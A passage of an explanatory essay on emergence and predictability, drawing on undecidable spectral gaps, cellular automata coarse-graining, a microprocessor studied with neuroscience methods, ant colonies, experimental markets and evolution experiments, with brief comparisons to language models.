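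The ground state again contains a record of a computation. The interactions force the particles into a pattern of squares of ever larger sizes, with a copy of the computation along one edge of each square. Larger squares have room for longer runs. A run that reaches the halting state adds a little energy. If the program halts, every square large enough for it to finish adds this energy, so the total grows with the grid. If the program never halts, no square adds any. Further interactions convert this difference in energy into the presence or absence of a gap.

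A finite grid of this kind can therefore look gapless at every size anyone has checked, and then suddenly develop a gap as it grows. No general method can compute the size at which this happens, so extrapolating from small grids must sometimes fail.

### Does it matter that real systems are finite?

Real magnets are finite, and Gu and colleagues concede that most scientists would call any finite system with finite energy computable. The Game of Life shows why. A closed grid of 100 by 100 cells has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰¹⁰. Within that many ticks, the grid must return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats forever. Running any pattern on this grid until it repeats is therefore enough to determine its fate.

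According to Tachikawa, Ippoliti and Caprara argued in 2021 that finite spin systems are computable on an actual computer, which would make the spectral gap result meaningless. Tachikawa replies that the work grows exponentially with the number of particles, so anyone making this argument must explain what it means to call a calculation possible when nobody could ever carry it out. Gu and colleagues also defend the result, noting that physicists understand real materials with concepts such as phase transitions, which strictly apply only to infinite systems.

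The objection is correct about any given piece of matter. Tachikawa's reply is reasonable, but it replaces one obstacle with another, since a method exists for a finite system but requires too much calculation. The objection is weaker against the result about growing grids. Each grid in the series is finite and computable, but there is no general rule for how large a grid one must study before trusting the trend.

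A language model that stops after a fixed number of tokens always halts, so the halting problem doesn't make its answer to a given prompt unknowable. Working out what the model can do across all possible prompts is also a finite task, but there are far too many prompts to try.

The physical examples may also be delicate. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial and say they don't know whether the results would survive small changes. Angelo Lucia, who helped extend the theorem from grids to one-dimensional chains in 2020, has since helped show that the extension is fragile. In the chain model, certain energy penalties and bonuses cancel almost exactly, and the undecidability depends on the tiny remainder. In *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026) add an extra penalty, which can be as small as one likes. In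 chains beyond a certain length, this penalty outweighs the remainder, so checking chains up to that length is enough to decide whether there is a gap. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional version has a similar weakness.

Undecidable problems can also have partial answers. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (Xu, Schötz and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap for an infinite system without edges and proves that the problem is still undecidable. But it also gives an algorithm that produces guaranteed upper limits on the gap, which move ever closer to the true value. No general method can determine how close they are, much as running a program for long enough can show that it halts but never that it will run forever.

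### Predicting less than everything

Most people who ask about a complex system don't want to know the state of every part. Israeli and Goldenfeld used the simplest cellular automata to test how much leaving out this detail helps with prediction. Each automaton is a row of cells that are on or off, and a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, and a rule assigns a next state to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

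They grouped the cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single coarse cell, and looked for a rule for the coarse cells that matched the original exactly. Summarising the cells and then running the coarse rule had to give the same result as running the original rule and then summarising, as in Carroll and Parola's test for emergence.

Under rule 146, for example, a cell is on at the next tick if it and both its neighbours are on, or if it is off and exactly one neighbour is on. The result looks random. If we divide the row into blocks of three, and colour a block black only if all three cells are on, then three ticks of rule 146 become one tick of rule 128, under which a block is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. So we can predict, without simulating the random-looking cells, that large black patches will shrink steadily from the edges whatever the cells around them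 are doing.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their symmetrical counterparts, and the search may have failed for these only because they lacked computing power. But many of the coarse versions are no easier to predict than the original rules. One version of rule 110, for instance, keeps 63 of the 64 possible kinds of six-cell block.

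Rule 110 is the most important case because it is universal, so some questions about its future are undecidable. It does have a trivial coarse version that is predictable. The rule can never produce the sequence 01010, so a coarse cell that records only whether its block is 01010 will have the value "no" at every step after the start. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, by Israeli and Goldenfeld, gives a better example, a universal automaton with 14 states per cell. Albert and Culik designed it and left part of its rule table open. If the gaps are filled suitably, the automaton has a four-state coarse version that never changes and that tracks three kinds of lasting structure while ignoring everything else.

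These predictions are modest but exact, and they show that a system can be irreducible in its details and still easy to predict in some other respect. Whether a chatbot can translate Portuguese is also a coarse question, so people might be able to answer it without predicting any of the chatbot's sentences, if someone finds the right high-level description.

Finding a coarse-grained description can be difficult even when all the rules are known. Israeli and Goldenfeld searched partly by brute force. There are 65,534 ways to sort the possible blocks of four cells into two groups, and more than four billion ways for blocks of five.

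### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether standard methods of analysis would find the right description of a system that engineers already understand. They used a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console. It includes all 3,510 of the chip's main transistors and reproduces the voltage on every wire. They treated the chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

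An electrical engineering student can explain how such a chip works. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. An adder does the arithmetic. It consists of logic gates, which consist of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see how much of this explanation the methods would recover.

| Method | What it found | What it missed or got wrong |
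|---|---|---|
| Mapping the wiring | Groups of transistors with similar connections, some with a real shared role | How the groups work together, and that all the transistors are physically of one type |
| Disabling one transistor at a time | 1,560 that stopped all three games from starting, 200 that stopped two and 186 that stopped only one | No transistor is "for" Donkey Kong, since each helps with simple operations such as addition |
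| Comparing activity with the picture | A few transistors whose switching closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel | Those transistors had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Comparing transistors with one another | Weak links between pairs, but strong coordination across larger groups | What the coordination was for |
| Averaging activity over a region | Rhythms much like those in brain recordings | The rhythms were by-products of the computation |
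| Using one region's past to predict another's future | Some true influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | In Pitfall, the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all the activity to six signals | Signals that matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | How the chip processes an instruction |

The findings were often true, and several resembled published findings about brains, but together they fell far short of the student's explanation. More data would not obviously have helped, since Jonas and Kording already had the state of every transistor at every moment.

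Jonas and Kording raise several objections themselves. Unlike a processor, a brain evolved and works in parallel on a vast scale, and a typical neuron has far more inputs than a transistor. Some methods may also suit brains better, for example if brain regions are more specialised than regions of the chip. They answer that the chip should have been the easier case, because it is small and deterministic, has one type of transistor, and allows any experiment. This is a fair answer to most of the differences, but it doesn't show that a method that fails on a chip must fail on a brain.

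Their own experiments were also limited. They studied only the first seconds of three games, with nobody at the controls, and each game uses many of the chip's functions at once. Disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been doing only addition. They also used the methods without any theory of what they might find, and they note that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them.

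The study is good evidence that these methods, used in this way, can miss how a system works even when the data are complete. It doesn't show that the chip's organisation can't be derived from its parts. The methods failed to explain the chip, but the simulation could still predict its behaviour. Working from the transistors and the game's code, it produced the opening frames of Donkey Kong without needing a description of what an adder is.

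## Ant colonies and markets: abilities that no single member has

The engineers who designed the Atari chip knew how its transistors combine to run a game. Nobody designed an ant colony and no ant gives the others orders, yet colonies find short routes to food and agree on a new home. Colonies and markets are good places to test whether simple parts can make a capable whole, because experimenters can study the members alone and then together. People who compare chatbots to ant colonies usually mean that simple parts can do this, but the comparison can't show what any particular chatbot can do.

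Sometimes a group just does more of what each member does. Weaver ants fold leaves by pulling on them. In an experiment reported in Scientific American, a single ant pulled 59 times its own weight on average, while each ant in a group of 15 pulled 103 times its weight. Pulling force isn't aggregative in Wimsatt's sense, because the ants help one another, but one ant can still pull a leaf. A group that does something no member does at all is more surprising, and it is harder to say whether someone who had studied only the members would have expected it.

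### How ants find the shorter path

Argentine ants mark the ground with a chemical called a pheromone as they walk, and other ants tend to follow it. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, studied the effects of this behaviour using a double bridge, which has two branches connecting a nest to a food source. Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz (2000), in *Inspiration for optimization from social insect behaviour*, describe a version in which one branch was twice as long as the other. In most of 14 runs, the colony came to prefer the short branch.

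No ant has to compare the branches for this to happen:

1. The first ants find no trail and choose at random, so about half take each branch.
2. The ants that go out and back by the short branch return first, having marked it twice.
3. Ants now leaving the nest find more pheromone on the short branch. More of them take it, and they add to the trail.

Colonies also settle on one branch when there is nothing to choose between them. In *The Self-Organizing Exploratory Pattern of the Argentine Ant* (1990), Deneubourg and colleagues used two branches of equal length. The ants used both about equally at first, but then a chance lead for one branch attracted more ants, and most of the traffic ended up there. The paper describes each ant's choice with a formula:

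P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / ((k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ)

P(A) is the probability that an ant takes branch A. A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches, and each passing ant adds one unit. The constant k sets how much pheromone is needed before the ants respond strongly to it, and n sets how sharply they respond to a difference between the branches. Values of about k = 20 and n = 2 fitted the experiments.

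If 30 ants have marked A and 10 have marked B, then P(A) = 50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400, or 0.74. With trails of 80 and 20 it is 100² / (100² + 40²), or 0.86. The table compares these results with a rule that has n = 1:

| Trail on A | Trail on B | A's share of the pheromone | P(A) if n = 2 | P(A) if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
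| 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 300 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

A branch's lead grows only if the branch's share of the ants is larger than its share of the pheromone. With n = 2, this happens once the trails are strong enough. For example, if branch A has 80 units of pheromone and the other branch has 20, A attracts 86% of the ants. With n = 1, it never happens, and a chance lead tends to shrink.

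The formula has no term for length. Length matters only because ants take longer to walk a longer branch. Someone who knew only the formula could not predict that the colony would choose the short branch, but someone who also knew the ants' walking speed and the layout of the bridge could. The colony's ability to find short paths therefore depends on both the ants and the ground they walk on.

The formula also turned out to be a poor guide to what an ant does. Researchers had fitted it to the behaviour of whole colonies, as Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual Rules for Trail Pattern Formation in Argentine Ants (Linepithema humile)*, point out. They filmed 12 groups of 1,000 ants exploring an empty arena a metre across, and estimated the pheromone at each spot from the number of ants that had crossed it. From about 600,000 short tracks, they found that an ant turns by an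 angle proportional to

(L − R) / (L + R)

where L and R are the amounts of pheromone just ahead of it on the left and right. This is a form of Weber's law, which describes many human senses too. Doubling both amounts makes no difference to the turn. It is a proportional response, like the rule with n = 1, and that rule doesn't let one branch win.

Perna and colleagues explain the conflict by the ants' unsteady walking. On the way to a fork, small turns towards the stronger side add up, while random wobbles partly cancel. If the pull to one side at each step is a tenth of the size of a typical wobble, the ant is on that side of its original line 54% of the time after one step and 84% of the time after 100 steps. A mild preference at each step becomes a strong preference at the fork. In one run of a simulation with the measured rule, about 70% of the ants ended up on one branch.

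Several different rules for single ants can produce the same curve for the colony, so watching a colony isn't enough to identify the rule. Simulations based on observations of single ants produced trails that were more winding than real ones and formed more loops. Perna and colleagues conclude that the response to a single pheromone can't fully explain the trails, and suggest that real ants may also keep track of their own direction and position.

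### Single ants and colonies choosing a nest

A shopper who can't decide between a cheap camera and a better, more expensive one may lean towards the expensive one after noticing a third camera that costs just as much but is worse. Being swayed by this decoy is a mistake, since nothing about the other two cameras has changed.

In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) tested *Temnothorax* ants, which move to new nests as a colony, for this error. They offered the ants two good nest sites, with or without an unattractive decoy. Single ants switched their preference between the good sites depending on the decoy, but whole colonies did not. This agrees with an earlier test of 26 colonies, described in Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*, in which the decoy resembled one of the good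 nests but had a brighter interior.

Averaging many ants' choices would cancel out random mistakes, but it can't fully explain this, because the decoy biases every ant in the same direction and averaging leaves that bias in place. Sasaki and Pratt explain it by the way a colony divides up the work, so that no ant has to make the whole decision. An ant that has seen only one site can't compare it with a decoy. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant uses a simple threshold to either accept a site and fetch other ants, or reject it and keep searching. The model reproduces the choices of real colonies without any ant comparing sites.

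The single ant's poor performance in the study is less of a failure than it sounds. *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals* notes that a worker rarely decides anything away from its colony and did not evolve to succeed alone. Testing it in isolation means giving one ant a task that ants normally do as a group.

Colonies can also choose worse than single ants. Sasaki, Granovskiy and Mann (2013), in *Ant colonies outperform individuals when a sensory discrimination task is difficult*, varied how much better one nest site was than the other. Colonies chose the better site more often than lone ants did when the difference was small, but less often when it was large. A mathematical model with positive feedback, in which ants that favour a site bring more ants to it, accounts for both results. When the sites are hard to tell apart, the feedback combines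 many weak impressions into a clear decision. A lone ant can usually recognise a large difference without help, whereas in a colony, early support for the worse site can still build up until the colony is committed to it.

So whether colonies of these ants choose better than single ants depends on how hard the choice is. Not every group that uses feedback is immune to decoys, either. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* (Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues, 2011) uses a general model to show that the best strength of feedback depends on the number of options. A group whose feedback has a fixed strength can therefore change its preference when it gets another option, which looks just like the error that Sasaki and Pratt's colonies avoided.

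### Moving a load through a maze

Comparing groups with individuals is difficult because they usually face different problems. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* (Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem that works at any size. Ants and people had to move a T-shaped load through three chambers joined by two narrow slits. The load gets through only after an indirect series of turns, and the obvious first move, pushing the long end into the slit, is wrong.

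The Weizmann Institute's *Ants vs. Humans* (2024) reports that ants worked alone, in groups of about seven and in groups of about 80, while people worked alone, in groups of six to nine and in groups of 26. The ants tried to carry the load home because they took it for food. In some trials the people wore masks and sunglasses and could not speak or gesture, so they had to communicate as the ants did, by pulling.

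Larger groups of ants did much better at the puzzle. Giancotti's *My Notes on: When Ants Are Smarter Than People* reports that very few single ants solved it, groups of seven solved it about half the time, and groups of 80 always solved it eventually. People working alone solved it in under 13 attempts about 60% of the time, compared with about 17% for silent groups of people and about 75% for groups that could talk.

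An ant that has just taken hold of the load pulls towards the nest. After about ten seconds, it starts to pull in whatever direction the load is already moving. Ants keep letting go and others replace them, so a few are always pulling towards the nest while many follow. Dreyer and colleagues simulated this rule, and the simulation closely matched the real groups.

When seven ants carry a load, one newcomer can turn it, so it wanders, but when 80 carry it, a newcomer has little effect and the load keeps going. If it hits a wall, it slides along until it reaches an opening. Dreyer and colleagues describe the steady motion as a short-term memory. The direction in which the ants are all pulling preserves information about where the load was heading a moment ago, which no single ant remembers. This shared direction also allows coarse-graining. *Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the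 physics of self-propelled particles* (2023) shows that a model first used for the movement of single cells can describe the ants and their load together as one large moving particle.

This can fairly be called "memory" if the word means that a past direction affects the present one, but a rolling boulder has memory in that sense too. The ants' memory helps them because it happens to suit the maze. A later study from the same laboratory supports this view. Popular Science reports that groups of nearly every size in that study solved easy mazes, and that large groups had a clear advantage only in hard ones.

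People in silent groups had good memories and could plan, yet they did worse together than alone. They tended to agree quickly on the most obvious move, which was usually a bad one in this puzzle, so one shouldn't expect silent groups to do this badly at every task. On average, people still outperformed ants, and only the best ant groups beat the worst human ones. Talking restored the people's performance, but the Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that talking groups of 26 did only about as well as their average member, and no better than their best.

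### Prices and scattered knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), saying that markets solve a problem no individual could solve. A planner would need to know which factory has an idle machine, which ship is sailing half empty and how badly each firm needs a material. Nobody has all this knowledge, and much of it changes before anyone could send it to a central office.

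In Hayek's example, a mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, and the price goes up. Firms that use tin now buy less of it or switch to something else, and the makers of the substitutes adjust in turn. Thousands of people end up saving tin, though hardly any of them know why it has become scarce. They only need to know the price, which summarises a huge number of local facts.

This is a persuasive account of what a price can do, but an example isn't evidence that prices reach the right level. Prices also leave out harm that falls on neither the buyer nor the seller, such as the damage a smelter does to a river.

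Vernon Smith studied the question in a classroom experiment, reported in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (1962). He divided students into buyers and sellers and gave each a card that no one else could see. A buyer's card listed the most they could pay for one unit of an imaginary good, and a seller's card listed the least they could accept. The students then called out bids and offers until they had made all the deals they wanted, and repeated this over several trading periods.

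In a small invented market, three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $4, and three sellers have costs of $3, $5 and $9. Theory predicts a price such as $6, at which two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so the market clears. Each trader knows only one of the six numbers, so none of them could calculate this price. Yet in Smith's experiments, groups of only a couple of dozen or so traders in effect worked out the price together, with prices moving close to the predicted level, usually within a few trading periods.

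### Traders who bid at random

Smith's students were intelligent and trying to make a profit, so the result might have depended on their good sense. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993) by replacing people with programs that bid at random. These "zero-intelligence" traders had no memory, learned nothing and did not try to make money.

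One type of program bid at random from 1 to 200. The other type also bid at random, but the market barred it from trading at a loss. A buyer could bid no more than the good was worth to it, and a seller could ask no less than its own cost. Gode and Sunder ran both types in five markets and had students trade in the same markets. They measured efficiency, which is the traders' total profit as a share of the largest total possible.

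In the invented market above, the largest total is $10, which the traders reach if the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $3 and $5 sellers. If the $4 buyer instead buys from the $3 seller, and the $10 buyer then buys from the $5 seller, the total is $1 + $5 = $6. The remaining buyer and seller can't trade without a loss, so efficiency is 60%.

The unrestricted programs reached between about 50% and 90%, depending on the market. The programs barred from losses averaged about 99% and the students about 98%, so this one restriction brought random bidding up to the level of human traders.

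The restriction works partly because every trade it still allows produces a gain. It also tends to send goods to the buyers who value them most, even though no buyer is trying to outbid another. If the $10 buyer bids at random between $0 and $10, and the $4 buyer between $0 and $4, the $4 buyer makes the higher bid only 20% of the time.

Gode and Sunder had also reported that the restricted programs' prices moved towards the predicted level. In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed that the average price matched the prediction because supply and demand in those markets were roughly mirror images of each other. If there are more sellers than buyers and every seller has a cost of $5, competition should push the price down to $5. But a random seller never asks for less than $5 and nearly always asks for more, so the average price stays too high however long the programs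 trade. Cliff and Bruten then built traders that adjust their profit margins in response to recent bids and deals, and these found the right price in markets where random traders failed.

The criticism is right about prices but barely weakens the result about efficiency. In the market with $5 sellers, random traders with enough time will still make all the worthwhile trades, but at the wrong prices. Anyone asking whether "the market works" without intelligent traders has to say whether they mean its prices or its efficiency.

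Gode and Sunder treat the no-loss rule as part of the market, but a real exchange can check only whether buyers can pay, not whether they value a thing at more than its price. People normally have to avoid bad deals themselves, so the rule restored some of the sense that Gode and Sunder had removed from the traders. That is still very little sense, and the students' much greater intelligence added nothing to their average efficiency.

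### What rational individuals leave open

Random traders can produce an orderly market, but even perfectly rational traders are not guaranteed to do so in an economy with many goods. Economists hoped to prove something like this guarantee, but the Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem, named after Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, showed in the early 1970s that they could not.

A rational consumer has consistent preferences and buys the best combination of goods she can afford. This restricts her behaviour a good deal. If she takes tea when she could have had coffee for the same money, she won't take coffee on another day when tea is just as affordable. The theorem concerns how much of this consistency survives when economists add up everyone's demands. They ask how far the amount that people want of each good exceeds the amount available, at every possible set of prices. Rationality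 guarantees roughly three things about the total:

- Small changes in prices cause only small changes in demand.
- Doubling every price, including wages, changes nothing.
- The goods people want to buy are worth as much in total as the goods they want to sell.

For any pattern of total demand that meets these conditions, one can invent rational consumers who would produce it, as long as no price is too close to zero and there are at least as many consumers as goods.

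The reason is that a change in price also makes some people richer and others poorer. Take a farmer who owns ten sacks of grain and likes to have equal amounts of grain and wine. If a sack costs the same as a bottle, she sells five sacks and buys five bottles. If the price of grain triples, she can afford 7.5 of each, so she sells only 2.5 sacks. It is rational for her to sell less at the higher price. If farmers like her reduce their sales by more than buyers reduce their purchases, raising the price makes the shortage worse.

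An economy of rational people can have several sets of prices at which every market clears, or prices that never settle down. In 1960, Herbert Scarf constructed an example with three goods and three consumers in which prices cycle forever if they rise for goods in short supply and fall for goods in surplus.

The theorem shows that knowing each member of an economy is rational is far too little information to predict how the whole will behave. This is consistent with reductionism, because a complete list of everyone's preferences and possessions does determine total demand. The theorem doesn't establish how real markets behave, since its proofs give consumers whatever tastes and possessions the mathematician needs. Real people's tastes and incomes may be spread out in a way that makes total demand much better behaved.

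### The same rules, with bad results

The double bridge also provides the simplest example of failure. In 18 of the runs that Bonabeau, Dorigo and Theraulaz describe, the experimenters opened only the long branch at first and added the short one 30 minutes later. The colonies kept using the long branch because each ant still followed the strong trail, which was already there. Argentine ants' pheromone lasts too long for the colony to switch. Perna and colleagues cite measurements in which extracts taken from ants took about four hours to lose half their activity.

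Some other ants avoid this problem. The black garden ant, *Lasius niger*, often turns back when it is walking nearly at right angles to the direction of its goal (Bonabeau, Theraulaz and colleagues, 1997). Since this happens mostly on the long branch, the colony can switch to a short branch that opens late. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992) found that these U-turns contribute much more to the choice of the short path than trail-laying in both directions does. So two species can behave almost identically on an ordinary double bridge, and opening the short branch late would reveal that only one of them can switch to it.

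Programmers ran into the same problem when they used the ants' method to plan routes, such as the shortest tour of a list of cities. Virtual ants leave more pheromone on the links of shorter tours. To stop the program from settling too early on a mediocre tour, programmers make the pheromone evaporate faster than it plausibly could in nature. The method still does poorly on problems generated uniformly at random, because it works by reinforcing pieces that many good solutions share, and random problems tend not to have such pieces.

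Following a trail can also kill ants. Army ants are nearly blind and follow the trail of the ants in front. If part of a column loses contact with the rest and crosses its own trail, the ants may start to follow one another in a circle, called an ant mill. Each ant in the mill is doing the same thing it does on a successful raid. The naturalist William Beebe described a mill in *Edge of the Jungle* (1921) that was about 370 metres round, and each ant needed two and a half hours to complete a lap. The ants circled for nearly two days, and many of them died before a few strayed from the path and led the survivors away.

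Markets can fail in a similar way, as Vernon Smith helped to discover. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets* (1988), Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams had people trade an asset that paid a dividend at the end of each trading period and was worthless after the last one. A typical design had 15 periods and a dividend of 0, 8, 28 or 60 cents with equal probability, or 24 cents on average. The traders all knew that a share was therefore worth 15 × 24 cents, or $3.60, at the start, and 24 cents less after every period.

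Prices should have fallen steadily from $3.60. In 14 of 22 experiments, they instead rose well above the value of the remaining dividends and then crashed. Bubbles were less common when traders had taken part in earlier sessions, but they still occurred.

The trading rules and the people were much the same as in 1962, but the good was different. Smith's earlier buyers had a fixed value on a card and could not resell what they bought, so a high price was a reason not to buy. A share can be worth buying at $5 if someone will pay $6 for it next period, and then a rising price attracts buyers, much as a strong trail attracts ants. Resale can't be the whole explanation, because Lei, Noussair and Plott (2001), in *Nonspeculative Bubbles in Experimental Asset Markets*, prevented traders from reselling and still saw bubbles. Some buyers must have been making mistakes. The 1962 classroom market gave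 students fewer opportunities for such mistakes.

Ants follow the scent when their colony finds the short path, when it gets stuck on the long one, and when they circle until they die. The students who found the right price in 1962 wanted a profit, and so did those who paid too much in 1988. No one could have predicted these different results from that alone. Simulations of ant trails and of ants moving a T-shaped load suggest that a fuller description would often allow a prediction, but it has to include how the members affect one another and what surrounds them, which are not facts about any single member.

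## Evolution: whether describing a process describes what it produces

An ant is part of its colony, so a rule about ants describes some of how the colony works. Natural selection isn't part of an eye. It is the process that produced eyes, and biologists can state it in three lines:

- Organisms vary.
- Offspring inherit much of this variation from their parents.
- Some variants leave more offspring than others.

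A description of how evolution works doesn't include eyes, wings or brains. "It only predicts the next word" is partly the same kind of statement, because developers pretrain language models to predict the next token. Two long experiments, one on computer programs and one on bacteria, show how much such a statement leaves undetermined about what the process produces.

### Programs that evolved a logic function

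In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) studied small programs that copy themselves with occasional errors. Each program was a ring of instructions drawn from a set of 26. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing. The population was limited to 3,600 programs, and every new copy replaced an existing one.

A program that ran faster could copy itself sooner. It could earn extra speed by reading strings of 32 bits and outputting the right answer to any of nine logic functions. Only one of the 26 instructions, `nand`, did logic. It gives 0 if both its inputs are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Computing a function that needed at least n uses of `nand` multiplied a program's speed by 2ⁿ.

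The hardest function, EQU, gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 wherever they differ, so for 1100 and 1010 the answer is 1001. It needs at least five uses of `nand`, for example:

```
a = nand(X, Y)
b = nand(X, a)
c = nand(Y, a)
d = nand(b, c)     1 where X and Y differ
e = nand(d, d)     1 where X and Y agree
```

EQU multiplied a program's speed by 32. Some of the steps towards it also paid, since outputting a earned a factor of 2 and outputting d a factor of 16. Lenski and colleagues then varied which functions earned a reward:

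| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row did not evolve EQU even though they went through more programs, about 21 million each on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions were rewarded. EQU evolved only where some simpler functions were useful, but no particular one was necessary.

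The three lines about natural selection are true of every population in the table, so they can't explain why some evolved EQU and others didn't. Knowing the rewards helps a great deal, but the 50 populations in the first row had the same rewards and ancestor. They differed only in their random mutations, and fewer than half evolved EQU.

Those that succeeded used different methods. Depending on the population, the first program to perform EQU relied on 17 to 43 of its instructions. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced step by step, this program was 60 instructions long, and disabling any one of 35 instructions destroyed the ability. The mutation just before EQU appeared had knocked out a simpler function and cut the program's fitness by more than half. Yet when the researchers reversed that mutation, EQU disappeared.

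The ancestor and a complete list of mutations determine the final program, just as the rules and a starting pattern determine everything that happens in the Game of Life. A short statement of the process is not enough to determine the program.

One could object that the researchers biased the experiment by rewarding convenient steps. They reply that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate steps, and that EQU never evolved without them. This is a good answer if the question is whether selection can build something complex. But it also means that the figure of 23 out of 50 doesn't show how often natural environments provide such steps.

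### Twelve flasks of bacteria

In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day, someone moves 1% of each population to a fresh flask containing a little glucose, and the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes between six and seven generations. The laboratory freezes a sample every 500 generations and can revive it later. The experiment is still running. *Return of the coli* (Barrick, 2025) reports that the latest samples come from generation 82,500.

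Because of a recipe from 1950, the flasks also contain citrate, at about twelve times the concentration of the glucose. *E. coli* typically can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. By about generation 31,500, however, one population included a few cells that could feed on citrate. Some 1,500 generations later, their descendants had multiplied so much that the flask turned cloudy. The laboratory suspected contamination, discarded the culture and restarted it from a frozen sample, but the flask turned cloudy again.

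By then, each population had gone through billions of mutations, enough for every ordinary one-letter change to its DNA to have occurred many times. The ability may have taken so long to appear, and appeared in only one flask, because it needed an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time. Or earlier mutations in that one population may have made the last step possible.

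Blount, Borland and Lenski tested these explanations in 2008 by reviving frozen bacteria from different generations and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation was the cause, early and late bacteria should have been equally likely to evolve the ability. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) reports that no citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor or 9 trillion cells descended from bacteria of the first 15,000 generations. The replays used 270 starting strains, according to *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population* (Blount, Barrick and colleagues, 2012). Thirteen of them produced citrate users, and all thirteen came from generation 20,000 or later. This is strong evidence that the population's history mattered.

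Blount and colleagues also found the mutation that produced the ability. *E. coli* has always had a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. In the bacteria that could use citrate, an error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and placed a second copy of the gene next to a kind of genetic switch, called a promoter, that works when oxygen is present.

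Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, concluded that the ability to use citrate had been rare in Lenski's experiment because of the experiment's conditions. They obtained 46 separate citrate-using mutants, some within a few dozen generations, by growing the bacteria on citrate alone, or with a little glucose or glycerol and a week between transfers instead of a day. Even Lenski's ancestral strain produced citrate users after nine weeks of this treatment.

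The transfer schedule probably explains much of the difference. When Blount and colleagues built a strain with a single active copy of the gene, it took more than 60 hours after the glucose ran out to start growing on citrate, and then grew only weakly. Daily transfers would not have given it that much time.

In *Similar Data, Different Conclusions*, Taylor describes the dispute that followed as more about semantics than science. This seems right about whether a relocated gene counts as "new genetic information", which doesn't affect what the bacteria can eat. But the effect of the conditions is a substantive finding. Under the same general process, the same ancestor gained the ability in weeks on one schedule, but on the other it took about 15 years and did so in only one of twelve flasks.

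Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, then inserted the active gene into strains from different points in the population's history. The gene already gave the ancestor an advantage of about 1%, near the limit of what they could measure, and it gave an advantage of 2.4% to a strain almost identical to the one in which the ability first arose. It was harmful in 11 of 23 other strains, and in five of these it reduced fitness by more than 20%. The researchers had instead expected the gene to become more useful as the generations passed.

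Leon and colleagues conclude that competition delayed the ability to eat citrate. Early on, other mutations improved growth on glucose by much more, so any weak citrate users would have died out before they could improve. The ability survived only once progress on glucose had slowed, in a lineage where the gene was again useful. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* identifies an earlier mutation that helped cells grow on acetate and also helped save the first citrate users from extinction. So history still mattered, but it did not steadily prepare the cells to eat citrate.

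Other changes were much easier to predict. All twelve populations came to grow faster on glucose, developed larger cells, and lost the ability to use the sugar ribose. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if life's history could run again from the distant past, it would produce a very different living world. Simon Conway Morris replied that selection repeatedly leads to the same few solutions. Blount describes Geerat Vermeij's survey of 78 major evolutionary innovations, 55 of which had evolved more than once.

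The bacteria give some support to both men. Anyone who knew that the flasks contained glucose could have predicted that the bacteria would get better at using it, but predicting the use of citrate would have required far more detail. Similarly, we can predict from a language model's training goal that its loss will fall, but the goal doesn't specify what the model will be able to do as a result.

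### What selection favoured and what the organism does

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but organisms don't generally work by calculating how many descendants they will have. This is easy to check in Lenski's programs, because one can read every instruction. Some are for copying and others are for logic, but none estimates how many descendants the program will have.

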